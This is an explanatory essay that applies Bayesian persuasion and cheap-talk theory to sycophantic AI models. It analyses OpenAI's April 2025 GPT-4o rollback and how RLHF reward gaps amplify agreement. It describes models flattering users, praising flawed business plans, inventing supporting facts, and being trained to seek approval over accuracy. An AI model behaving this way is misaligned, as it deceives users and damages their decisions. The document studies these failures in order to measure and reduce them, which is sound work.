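# Sycophantic AI models as intermediaries between developers and users

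## Developer, model and user as a chain of communication

Sycophancy in an AI model is a tendency to affirm or please the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. It matters to the developer as well as the user, because the developer usually has views about what users should hear and writes them down, but relies on the model to convey them. A sycophantic model is therefore an intermediary between a developer with information to disclose and a user with a decision to make. Economists have long studied intermediaries of this kind, such as a chief executive who relays the board's news to staff. Their theory helps to show how much of the information a developer meant to disclose still reaches the user.

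A user might ask a chatbot whether their business plan is sound. The developer wants the chatbot to point out any serious flaw, but the model writes the answer, and training that rewarded answers people liked has left it leaning toward praise. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* describes a similar case from the spring of 2025, in which a user said ChatGPT had called a gag business idea genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it.

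Economists call the party with the information the sender and the party who makes the decision the receiver. An intermediary, or mediator, receives the sender's information and decides what to pass on. *Bayesian Persuasion with Mediators* (Arieli, Babichenko and Sandomirskiy, 2022) studies a chain of this kind in which each mediator has its own aims. Here, the developer is the sender, the model is the mediator, and the user is the receiver.

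The developer is an unusual sender because nobody at the company reads the user's plan. The developer instead supplies a disclosure design, which is a rule for what users should be told in which circumstances. The rule is expressed in a specification, in system prompts (standing instructions that precede a conversation) and in training targets. OpenAI publishes part of its rule as the Model Spec, which *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents as a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. Applying such a rule to a particular plan gives the verdict, "sound" or "flawed", that the user should get. The same model produces both this verdict and the answer the user sees, whereas a board and its chief executive are separate parties. The economic analysis still applies as long as a tendency to seek the user's approval can make the answer differ from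 the verdict.

### Why flattery cannot raise an informed user's average belief

Suppose that 30 of every 100 plans like this one are sound. The user's prior, the probability they give to "my plan is sound" before reading any answer, is 0.3. Their posterior, q, is the probability they give it after reading the answer. Suppose also that the user gains 1 by launching a sound plan, loses 1 by launching a flawed one, and neither gains nor loses anything by not launching. The user launches if q is at least 0.5. Without advice, the user does not launch.

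A model that passed on every verdict would praise the 30 sound plans and criticise the 70 flawed ones. A sycophantic model might praise all 30 sound plans and also 30 of the flawed ones. Economists call this garbling. The intermediary passes on a blurred version of the signal it received, which can lose information but cannot add any.

How a user should interpret praise from such a model depends on whether the user is informed or naive. An informed user allows for the model's bias. This user knows that 60 plans in 100 earn praise and that half of those are sound, so praise moves q to 0.5. The model criticizes only flawed plans, so criticism moves q to 0. The average posterior is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, which equals the prior.

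The best-known example in the field comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A prosecutor faces a judge who thinks the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must report the result honestly. To get the most convictions, the prosecutor chooses an investigation that always incriminates guilty defendants and incriminates innocent ones three times in seven. The judge then convicts 60 percent of defendants, despite knowing that 70 percent of all defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

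The following table shows how the results for the business plan change with the level of flattery. The last column is the decision value, which is how much better the user's choices turn out, on average, because of the reports.

| Model's rule | Plans praised per 100 | Informed user's q after praise | Informed user's average q | Naive user's average q | Decision value, informed user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
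| Criticise every flawed plan | 30 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Praise 10 of the 70 flawed plans | 40 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Praise 30 of the 70 flawed plans | 60 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Praise everything | 100 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0 |

The informed user's average belief does not change, because the more plans are praised, the less the user infers from praise, and this discount exactly cancels the extra praise. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this is the only limit, since some reporting rule can produce any spread of posteriors that averages to the prior. An intermediary is more limited because it can only garble what it receives. Arieli and colleagues describe the result as a mean-preserving contraction of the original spread of beliefs, which pulls the posteriors toward one another and leaves their average unchanged. For example, if the developer's verdicts would put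 the user's belief at 0 or 1, the model can move those beliefs inward, but if they would only put it at 0.2 or 0.6, no garbling could raise it to 0.7.

Flattery still does harm in the informed user's columns. In the third row, criticism proves there is a flaw, so the answers carry information, but they are worth nothing to the user because praise leaves the user exactly undecided between launching and staying out. Whether a sycophantic model would garble its answers that much depends on how approval varies with belief.

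Naive users take the report at face value, so any praise moves q to 1. For them, flattery does raise the average belief, which reaches 1 in the last row. All 100 users in that row launch, 30 gain and 70 lose, and the average result is a loss of 0.40, which is worse than if the model had said nothing. Most real users presumably fall somewhere between the two types.

### Commitment, cheap talk and babbling

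The informed user in the table knows the model's rule, and the model sticks to it. Economists call this commitment, meaning that a party binds itself to a reporting rule before the facts are known, and those who respond can see the rule. In the chain that Arieli and colleagues study, the sender commits first, the mediator sees that choice and commits to its own rule, and the receiver sees both rules, all before the facts are known. Commitment is a strong assumption, but Kamenica and Gentzkow list settings that come close to it, such as a school that adopts a coarse grading policy or a drug company that must register a trial before it enrols anyone.

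Without commitment, communication becomes cheap talk, in which the sender is bound by no reporting rule and its messages carry no direct penalty and cannot be verified. The sender looks at the facts first and then says whatever serves it best. Such talk can be completely uninformative. Suppose the model earns approval whenever the user comes away thinking well of a plan, regardless of the plan's quality. If users believed praise, the model would gain the most approval by praising every plan, and its praise would then carry no information. An outcome in which reports carry no information about the facts is called babbling. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024), a set of MIT course slides, gives a case in which the sender always wants the receiver to take the same one of two actions, and babbling is the only possible outcome.

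Babbling is also one possible outcome of every cheap-talk game, even when the parties' interests agree. If the user ignores the answers, the model gains nothing by fitting them to the facts, and the user is right to ignore answers that do not fit the facts. A sender can avoid this problem by committing to a rule, because the rule then determines what each message means.

However, cheap talk can be informative even when the speaker only wants a yes. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller wants a sale but does not care which good the buyer chooses. The seller therefore has no reason to lie about which is better, so the buyer can believe the recommendation, and in the worked example the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3. By the same reasoning, a user with two plans and no favourite might get an honest answer about which is better, even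 from a model whose opinion on whether a single plan is good is worthless.

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) argues that a language model lacks commitment because it gives its advice after seeing the input and cannot bind itself to a rule that outsiders can verify. The second reason is the stronger. Training usually settles a model's habits before any particular user arrives, so in a sense the rule does come before the input, but users cannot inspect that rule and can at best infer it from many answers. A developer can publish its own rule, which looks more like commitment, but publishing a rule does not make the model follow it. Neither assuming commitment nor assuming its absence fits well, so it helps to work with both assumptions. The commitment case at least gives an upper limit on how well the sender can do, since Kamenica and Gentzkow show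 that a sender who can commit does at least as well as the same sender in any other communication game.

### The user's interests and the user's approval

Calling a sycophantic model "biased toward the user" can mean two things, and they lead to opposite conclusions.

Leaning toward the user could mean that the model serves the user's interests, so that it does well when the user decides well. Such a model would tell the user about the flaw. Wolitzky notes that full disclosure is possible even under cheap talk if sender and receiver rank the receiver's actions in the same way in every circumstance.

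Bias could also mean that the model seeks the user's approval, and sycophancy is bias in this second sense. The approval function, v(q), gives how much approval the model earns when the user ends up with belief q. The problem arises because v(q) depends only on the user's belief, not on whether the plan is sound.

Definitions of sycophancy vary, but *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025), a critical review, finds that they share a worry that models put approval ahead of factual or balanced output. An early description by Ajeya Cotra, quoted in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), says sycophants do whatever makes you "short-term happy" regardless of the long-term consequences. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) offers a three-part test: the user gives a cue, such as a belief or a self-image, the response moves toward it, and in doing so the response gives up some independent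 judgment or needed correction. Under that test, a warm answer is not sycophantic, and neither is honest agreement that a plan is good.

OpenAI's current Model Spec draws much the same line. According to a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people where they most need its abilities. OpenAI also warns there against the opposite error, a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants. Users' interests are harder to observe than their approval, because nearly all users can say whether they liked an answer, but few can say right away whether it improved their decision.

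Users may approve of an answer because it is pleasant to believe or because it agrees with what they already think. The business plan example tends to blur the two, since praise satisfies both when the plan's author is proud of it. But if an anxious author writes "I suspect this is hopeless", the pleasant answer is "no, it's promising", while the answer that agrees is "yes, it is". *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) describes a related division in research. Work on substantive sycophancy changes the opinion a user voices and checks whether the model's judgment shifts with it. Work on social sycophancy looks at excessive praise and validation, which can occur without a change in the model's judgment. Agreement need not be pleasant, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists validating doubts and fuelling anger among the faults of a model that aimed to please.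 A formal model's results depend heavily on which source of approval it assumes. An approval function that depends on q alone captures the appeal of a pleasant belief, but agreement also depends on what the user believed beforehand.

### Where a language model does more than garble

The mediators in Arieli and colleagues' paper can only screen the information that reaches them and "cannot generate new information". A language model is trained on a great deal of text about business, so it may spot a flaw that the developer's rules don't cover, and the user then learns more than the developer put in. Economists have also modelled intermediaries who add information, but the results differ, and a conclusion about pure garbling applies to a language model only where the model's own knowledge matters little.

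When asked about the plan, a model might also cite a market survey that does not exist. A fully informed user knows the model would have invented a survey for any plan, and so discounts it like any other praise. A user who does not know the model's habits may take it as evidence. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes a bot that will assert false facts to validate the user from a "factual" bot that only chooses which true facts to mention. The factual bot is much closer to the economists' intermediary.

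The first kind of invention does not seem rare, at least in conversations that have gone badly wrong. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that 37.5 percent of chatbot messages in its logs ascribed grand significance to the user, and 3.6 percent claimed that other people admire the user. A chatbot has no information to support most of these claims. Because the logs record delusional spirals, the rates may be far lower in ordinary use.

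The theory also assumes that the intermediary acts strategically, which current models may not do. Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested eight language models in a standard cheap-talk game. The model sees a number between 0 and 1 and sends a message to a receiver, who tries to guess the number. The model's payoff is highest when the guess is too high by a set amount. When that amount is 0.12, a strategic sender can reveal at most which of two intervals contains the number. This scores 0.18 on a scale from 0 for uninformative messages to 1 for full disclosure. The models scored about 0.82, excluding one that often broke the required format. They mostly reported the true number plus their bias, and telling them to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. Some could play the strategic game, since the reasoning models often named a correct interval once a prompt told them how many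 intervals there should be.

The experiment is only partly encouraging about how much information survives. The bias in it was a stated number, constant across messages, so a receiver who knew it could subtract it. Nobody tells the owner of a business plan how much of a model's praise to discount. If the model calls every plan excellent, discounting the praise wouldn't help, because it doesn't distinguish good plans from bad ones.

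## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and the training that produces the bias

For a few days in April 2025, ChatGPT ran on an update to GPT-4o that flattered people so much that OpenAI withdrew it. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI already had a written rule against flattery. It published two posts about the episode, a short one within days and a longer one on 2 May, which partly explain how it trained a model that broke that rule.

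### What OpenAI changed and what its tests missed

Once a model has learned to predict text, OpenAI trains it further in two steps. The model first learns to imitate good answers from people or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model answers prompts, OpenAI rates the answers using a set of reward signals, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct, safe or in line with the Model Spec, and others measure whether users like it. The weight on each signal shapes the model's final behaviour.

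The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users' ratings can also favour agreeable answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In an early assessment, OpenAI suspected that the combination had weakened its main reward signal, which until then had held sycophancy in check. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. The shorter post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither post reports an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so the thumbs signal is a likely but unproven cause.

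Before launching the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations (fixed sets of test prompts), safety checks, hands-on sessions with in-house experts, and an A/B test with a small number of users. The offline results generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some experts said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some worried more about the change in tone and style. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but none of the launch tests measured it. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' approval, despite the experts' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

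The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the new reward signal also came from thumbs ratings. A model trained to earn thumbs-up should do well on a test that counts them, whether it earns them with better answers or with flattery. The experts had only an impression, but it did not depend on whether users had enjoyed the answers.

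The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the harm quickly. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to treat behavioural problems, including those of personality and deception, as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing and let some users try models early. In its first post, it had promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback. That should help when a user asks about a business plan, because the owner of a flawed plan may be less pleased with the praise a year later. But long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval, and a user who never discovers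 the flaw will stay satisfied.

### The written rule and how well models follow it

The 11 April version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), dated two weeks before the update, has a section headed "Don't be sycophantic". Under this rule, the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question, and the model should not change its stance solely to agree. When users ask for a critique, the model should be "a firm sounding board" rather than "a sponge that doles out praise". The *Model Spec* also prohibits white lies, even to make someone feel better.

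In one of the Spec's examples, a user asks what the model thinks of a haiku that ignores the traditional 5-7-5 syllable pattern. The answer that OpenAI marks as a violation contains no obvious falsehood, but it praises the poem's vivid details without mentioning the missing pattern. The rule is a default that users can override by explicitly asking for something else, but the GPT-4o update flattered people who had not asked for flattery.

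OpenAI acknowledged in the same document that its production models did not yet fully reflect the Spec. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models adhere to such documents, uses the April update as an example, setting OpenAI's statement that the Spec discourages sycophancy beside its admission about the thumbs data. In its first post, OpenAI described such user ratings as one of the ways it teaches models to apply the Spec's principles, so data meant to help teach models to avoid sycophancy probably contributed to it.

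The rule has since been revised several times. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list an August 2026 update that clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The October 2026 revision arranges the Spec under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It drops most of the detailed style guidance but keeps a stronger default of approaching questions objectively. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that wish merely from what it thinks they want to hear. Mowshowitz compared the two latest versions line by line and found them similar in philosophy and in practice.

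A new subsection on context covers how past conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what people intend. This may make the rule harder to follow, because the same memories are also good evidence of what a person would like to hear. OpenAI had already seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases in 2025.

OpenAI repeated in October 2026 that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. It measures the gap with GPT-5 Thinking, which is given the Spec, the conversation and a rubric, and scores each answer five times for compliance on a scale from 1 to 7. The median score determines whether the answer counts as compliant. The measure covers the Spec in general, so a model's score could improve even if the model flatters users as much as before.

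### How reward tilts a model's answers

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) pushes a model toward agreeing with users. In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they would choose, and developers then train the chatbot to score highly with the reward model.

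The analysis covers prompts in which the user signals a false belief, such as a message from someone who plainly thinks a flawed business plan is sound. An answer either agrees with the belief or corrects it. A model's policy is its probability of giving each possible answer, and its sycophancy is the average probability that it agrees on such prompts. Errors that the model would make without any hint from the user do not count as sycophancy.

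Training starts from a base policy and looks for a new policy with a high average reward. It also charges a price for moving away from the base policy. The price is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, divided by a number β. A large β makes movement cheap, so β measures how hard training pushes toward reward. The best policy under this trade-off has an exact formula:

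P(y) = P₀(y) · exp(β · r(y)) / Z

Here P₀(y) is the probability of answer y under the base policy, r(y) is its reward, and Z is the average of exp(β · r) under the base policy, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Each answer's new probability is its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward.

The earlier example of 100 business plans, 70 of them flawed, shows how quickly this can matter. Suppose the base policy praises every sound plan and praises a flawed one with probability 1/7, or 10 of the 70, and that praising a flawed plan earns a reward of 1 while criticizing it earns 0. The formula multiplies the odds of praise for a flawed plan, which start at 1 to 6, by exp(β). Training changes nothing for the sound plans, which already get praise every time.

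| Optimisation pressure β | Odds of praise multiplied by | Flawed plans praised, of 70 | Decision value, informed user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base policy) | 1.0 | 10 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 15 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 22 | 0.08 |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 30 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 39 | 0 |

At β = 1.5, the model's advice has become worthless to an informed user. The developer's rule and the reward are the same in every row, and only the strength of the training differs.

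Shapira and colleagues' central theorem covers any trait of an answer, which they write as g. Training changes the average level of the trait by

Cov(g, exp(β · r)) / Z

where the covariance is taken over answers from the base policy. Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. So training strengthens a trait when the answers that have it are over-represented among the high-reward answers the base model already gives. It makes no difference whether anyone wanted the trait.

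An answer either agrees or corrects, so the change in the probability of agreement is p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z, where p is the base policy's probability of agreeing, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(β · r) among agreeing and correcting answers. At β = 1 in the example, the change is 1/7 × 6/7 × (2.72 − 1) / 1.25, or about 0.17, which raises the probability of praise for a flawed plan from 0.14 to 0.31.

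The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the base policy nearly always gives the same answer. If a model nearly always answers correctly whatever the user believes, training has little agreement to amplify, at least under moderate pressure. Training is probably more likely to amplify sycophancy in judgments of business plans than in arithmetic, because a base model could plausibly judge many plans either good or bad.

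When β is small, the direction of change depends on the mean reward gap, which is the average reward of agreeing answers minus the average reward of correcting ones. If the gap is positive, light training increases sycophancy. In the example, the gap is 1, and at β = 0.1 the approximation gives a rise of 1.2 percentage points, compared with 1.3 from the exact formula.

Average rewards can mislead under heavier training, because exp(β · r) gives much more weight to the highest rewards. Suppose criticism always earns 0, while nine in ten praising answers earn −1 and the tenth, which is unusually charming, earns 4. Praise then earns −0.5 on average, and training at β = 0.1 makes it slightly rarer. At β = 1, training multiplies the odds of praise by almost six. A developer who checked only average scores, or only a lightly trained version, would wrongly expect heavier training to make praise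 rarer.

Developers can also use a reward model without retraining the chatbot. In best-of-N selection, the model drafts N answers and the user sees the one with the highest reward. Shapira and colleagues show that this changes the average level of a trait g by N · Cov(g, Uᴺ⁻¹), where U is the share of base-policy answers that score no higher than a given answer. As N grows, the answers with the highest rewards again count for more. If every praising answer outscored every critical one in the business plan example, the user would see criticism only when all N drafts were critical, which has probability (6/7)ᴺ. With four drafts, 32 of the 70 flawed plans would get praise on average, which is already enough to eliminate the decision value.

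### How raters put the gap into the reward

Optimisation can amplify a reward gap but not create one, so when people's comparisons determine the reward, the gap must come from those comparisons. Reward models commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two answers' rewards equals the log-odds that raters choose one over the other. In the business plan example, the reward gap of 1 means that raters choose praise over criticism 73 percent of the time.

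Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting answer can produce a gap in mean reward between the two kinds of answer. Shapira and colleagues therefore define a mixed-pair bias statistic, the average log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer in such pairs. If the raters' preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model, agreeing answers have a higher mean reward than correcting ones exactly when this statistic is positive.

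The statistic averages log-odds, so a few strong rejections can outweigh many mild preferences. Suppose raters choose agreement 60 percent of the time in nine-tenths of the mixed pairs, and only 1 percent of the time in the rest, where the flattery is outrageous. Agreement wins 54 percent of comparisons overall, yet the statistic is about −0.09, so light training would reduce sycophancy. This offers some hope for rating schemes in which people reliably reject the worst flattery.

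Real preferences rarely fit the model exactly. Shapira and colleagues show that the gap is at least the bias statistic minus ε / (δ(1 − δ)), where ε is the reward model's average error on mixed pairs and all the probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. With δ = 0.1 and an average error of two percentage points, the gap must be positive once the statistic exceeds 0.22, which corresponds to roughly a 55–45 preference for agreement. If the raters' bias is weaker than that, the sign of the gap is uncertain.

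Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder or saves the user's face. They might also share the user's mistake and choose the answer they believe. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that bias from shared mistakes is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. They did not test this, but ChatGPT's thumbs buttons create a similar situation, since the user who proposes a plan also rates the response to it. One difference is that a thumbs-up rates a single answer, whereas the theory deals with comparisons. Using paid raters would avoid having users rate answers to their own prompts, but paid raters may have biases of their own. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that stressful working conditions could shift many raters' choices in the same direction, which averaging would not remove. They have a plan for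 testing this hypothesis but have not yet tested it.

The mean reward gap also helps explain OpenAI's remark that changes which looked good separately did harm together. OpenAI often tests adjustments independently and then combines them into one model. When a developer adds up several reward signals, the total gap is the weighted sum of their gaps. Suppose the main signal has a gap of −1, which favours correction, and each of two new signals has a gap of +2. If one new signal gets a fifth of the weight and the main signal gets the rest, the total is −0.4, and under light training a test of that change would show no rise in sycophancy over the base policy. If both new signals get a fifth, the total is +0.2, and training pushes toward agreement. The numbers are invented, and OpenAI named only one new reward signal, but the example shows how changes can pass separate tests and still cause sycophancy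 when combined.

### What the reward models favoured

Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models have such gaps. They took factual questions with known answers from a standard sycophancy test set and added a user's mistaken view. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer but admitted being unsure. In others the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt the researchers generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored all 128 with publicly available reward models.

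Agreement earned the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. The rate was slightly higher when the user challenged the model, and similar across question sets and types of reward model. These reward models favoured correction most of the time, so a developer who looked only at the overall pattern might have missed that training would still push the model toward the user's mistake on a large minority of prompts.

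The researchers then tested whether the gap predicts how optimisation changes sycophancy. They sorted the prompts by the sign of the gap, using answers from one model, and ran best-of-N selection on another. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on those where the reward favoured correction. This is good evidence for the mechanism, since the same procedure raised or lowered sycophancy depending on the sign of a gap measured beforehand.

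They also compared a chatbot before and after full reinforcement learning, and found it more sycophantic afterwards across the whole set of prompts, even though the reward favours correction on most of them. In the theory, the overall change depends on the average size of the shifts, not their number, so large shifts toward agreement on a minority of prompts could outweigh smaller shifts toward correction. The highest-scoring answers might also matter more than the averages.

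These experiments tested public reward models rather than OpenAI's, and used trivia questions rather than personal plans. The agreeing answers came from models instructed to agree, so they might differ from the flattery a model produces unprompted. The 30 to 40 percent figure is therefore weak evidence of how often ChatGPT's training rewarded flattery in April 2025. But the experiments do show that reward models can favour agreement even on questions with a clear right answer, where a correction should be easiest to recognise.

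### A penalty on agreement

If the trouble is that agreement earns extra reward, a developer can subtract the extra. Shapira and colleagues look for the policy that stays as close as possible to the fully trained one without agreeing with false beliefs more often than the base policy did. The answer is ordinary RLHF with a corrected reward. When the user's belief is false, every agreeing answer loses an amount

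λ = max{0, (1/β) · ln(m₁ / m₀)}

with m₁ and m₀ defined as before. If training would not have increased agreement, λ is zero and nothing changes. In the business plan example λ is 1 at every β, which cancels the reward for praise exactly and keeps the number of flawed plans praised at 10. Those 10 remain, since the penalty stops amplification and does not repair the base policy. Within the agreeing answers, and within the correcting ones, it leaves the ranking alone, so the model still learns to write clearly or to be polite.

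A separate λ for every prompt would be impractical at scale, so the researchers also derive a version with one penalty for all false-belief prompts. This version holds agreement down on average, though agreement may still rise on particular prompts. They did not train a model with either version. They cite Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted an agreement signal from the reward and found that best-of-N selection then produced less sycophancy. Nobody in that line of work has yet shown how much of RLHF's other benefits the smallest sufficient penalty preserves.

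Training needs a reliable detector of agreement, and this is the weak point. A developer could use another language model to judge each answer, train a small classifier, or look for agreement in the chatbot's internal activations. All of these methods make mistakes, because people often imply their beliefs without stating them, and an answer can endorse a plan just by emphasising some facts over others. The mistakes matter more under strong optimisation, because training will reinforce answers that earn the reward for agreement without triggering the detector, which might include warm answers that never quite call the plan sound.

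The formula also requires the developer to know when the user is wrong, which is easy for trivia but hard for business plans, where nobody is sure of the answer. Penalising all agreement would avoid this problem but would also push the model to find fault with sound plans. The penalty works best where the developer has a reliable verdict to compare the answer with, and it helps least with the open-ended personal questions for which OpenAI said people had come to rely on ChatGPT.

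### Whether a trained model counts as a player

One might object that the economic theory assumes a strategic player, whereas a language model wants nothing and produces text as its training disposes it to.

The formula for the trained policy is the exact solution to an optimization problem: maximize the average reward minus a penalty for departing from the base policy. Training therefore selects a policy that behaves as if it sought approval, whatever goes on inside the model. Biologists can treat a plant as if it were trying to catch more light for a similar reason, because natural selection shaped it.

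The accuracy of this description depends on β. At very high β the model gives only the highest-reward answers, like the single-minded intermediary of economic theory, while at very low β it mostly behaves as it did before optimisation. In the business plan example with β = 1.5, the model praises 43 percent of flawed plans, while a pure maximiser of the same reward would praise all of them. A theory that assumes perfect approval-seeking will therefore tend to overstate how much the reward changes a real model's behaviour, but will become more accurate as developers optimise harder.

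The as-if goal comes from training, which helps explain why the models in Hasani Balyani and colleagues' cheap-talk experiment barely responded to a prompt to maximise their own payoff. Such a prompt instructs a policy that training has already shaped, and it may not make that policy a good strategist. The result is evidence against treating models as players who reason their way to the best lie, but it does not settle whether training has biased them toward seeking approval.

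A clever player in a real game would foresee that constant praise loses its effect and would hold some back. Training against a fixed reward doesn't make this adjustment. In the example, the number of flawed plans praised keeps rising past 30 as β rises, although informed users stop acting on praise at that point. Users' growing distrust can affect the model only through new ratings in a later round of training, and only if distrustful users rate flattery lower.

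Training also rewards the text of an answer, while the approval function v(q) depends on the belief the answer leaves behind. The two should rise together when users like an answer because it raised their hopes, but not for the anxious author who suspects that the plan is hopeless. Shapira and colleagues measure agreement with the user's stance, and agreeing with this author would not raise the author's hopes. Their results therefore support an approval function that rises with q mainly for users who already believe in their plans.

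Shapira and colleagues also assume unlimited comparison data and perfect optimisation. In practice, reward models learn from finite data, and training can produce answers that exploit the reward models' errors, so a trained model may depart from the formula in ways unrelated to what people approve of.

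## One approval-seeking model between a committed developer and a user

A model that seeks approval will blur the developer's verdicts whenever that earns more approval than passing them on. Arieli and colleagues prove a theorem that identifies which verdicts such a model would pass on unchanged. The theorem covers intermediaries in general and assumes that the developer and the model both commit to their rules. The business-plan example below, including all its numbers, illustrates the theorem but does not come from their paper.

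### The straight-line test

Imagine a graph of the approval function, with the user's belief q along the bottom and the model's approval v(q) up the side. Suppose the developer's design would leave each user with one of two beliefs, q₁ or q₂. Mark both points on the graph and join them with a straight line. The two beliefs get through to the user if the line lies on or above the graph everywhere between them. Arieli and colleagues call such a pair affine dominating, and write the condition as

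α · v(q₁) + (1 − α) · v(q₂) ≥ v(α · q₁ + (1 − α) · q₂)

for every α between 0 and 1.

The condition compares passing on the developer's verdicts with blurring them, for the same batch of plans. Suppose the verdicts would put users at 0 or 1, and the model instead gives the same noncommittal answer to equal numbers of flawed and sound plans. Users who get that answer believe 0.5. If v(0) = 0 and v(1) = 1, passing on the verdicts would have given the model an average of 0.5 per plan, which is the height of the line at 0.5. The noncommittal answer gives it v(0.5), so blurring is better for the model if v(0.5) is 0.7 and worse if it is 0.4. Other mixtures of flawed and sound plans correspond to other points along the line, so the model has no reason to blur anything exactly when the graph never rises above the line.

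A developer can't do better with a design that the model would garble, because the developer could issue the garbled version directly. The model would pass that version on unchanged, since it could already have garbled the original design further and chose not to. The developer can therefore consider only designs that the model would pass on unchanged. With two possible facts, sound or flawed, the developer also needs no more than two verdicts.

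A second graph plots the developer's own payoff at each belief. Lines on this graph join every pair of points whose beliefs pass the test on the approval graph, and the developer's best payoff is the height of the highest line at the prior. Without an intermediary, the developer could join any pair of points, which is the method Kamenica and Gentzkow use for direct persuasion.

The theorem needs a rule for ties, so Arieli and colleagues assume that an intermediary passes information on unless it earns strictly more by garbling it. This is a generous assumption about a language model, and it matters most when approval is linear.

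### One intermediary never helps the sender

The theorem implies that adding one intermediary can lower the sender's best payoff but cannot raise it, because the test removes some of the sender's options and adds none. This result does not hold with two or more intermediaries.

This result concerns the sender's payoff, however, not how much the receiver learns. In one of the paper's examples, the prior is 0.5, and a sender who could speak directly would leave the receiver with a belief of either 0.2 or 0.8. The intermediary would garble that pair, so the sender's best alternative is 0.14 or 0.8. This tells the receiver more because the lower belief is further from the prior. A receiver can therefore gain from an intermediary if the sender would otherwise withhold information.

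The same could happen with a developer that has its own reasons to keep users hopeful, such as a company that sells services to people starting businesses. If the developer only wants users to decide well, its payoff is the same as the user's, and the intermediary can't improve it.

### Four shapes of approval

To apply the test, suppose a sound plan returns 1, a flawed plan returns nothing, and launching either costs c. A user who thinks the plan is sound with probability q expects to earn q − c by launching, so they launch when q is at least c. Let c be 0.4, so launching a sound plan gains 0.6 and launching a flawed one loses 0.4. The user is informed, and the developer wants the user to decide well.

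If 30 in 100 plans are sound, a user without advice stays out and earns nothing. Full disclosure lets the user launch only the sound plans, which is worth 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. If 60 in 100 are sound, a user without advice launches and earns 0.2 on average. Full disclosure raises this to 0.36, so its decision value is 0.16.

The simplest approval function is linear, v(q) = q. The line between any two points on its graph lies exactly on the graph, so every pair of beliefs gets through the model. Average approval equals the average belief, which for an informed user is always the prior, so the model earns 0.3 whether it tells the truth, flatters or says nothing. Its honesty therefore depends entirely on the rule for ties, and if the graph bent even slightly downward, the model would gain by garbling.

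If approval is convex, its graph curves upward and a line between any two points on it lies on or above the curve, so the model gains nothing by withholding information. With v(q) = q² and a prior of 0.3, for example, telling the truth earns an average approval of 0.3, while silence earns only 0.09. Approval would have this shape if users valued a move from fairly confident to certain more than a move from hopeless to doubtful. The user's own decision payoff is also convex, at zero up to c and then rising in a straight line, because users can ignore information that doesn't help them. A model that earned approval only when users did well would therefore disclose everything.

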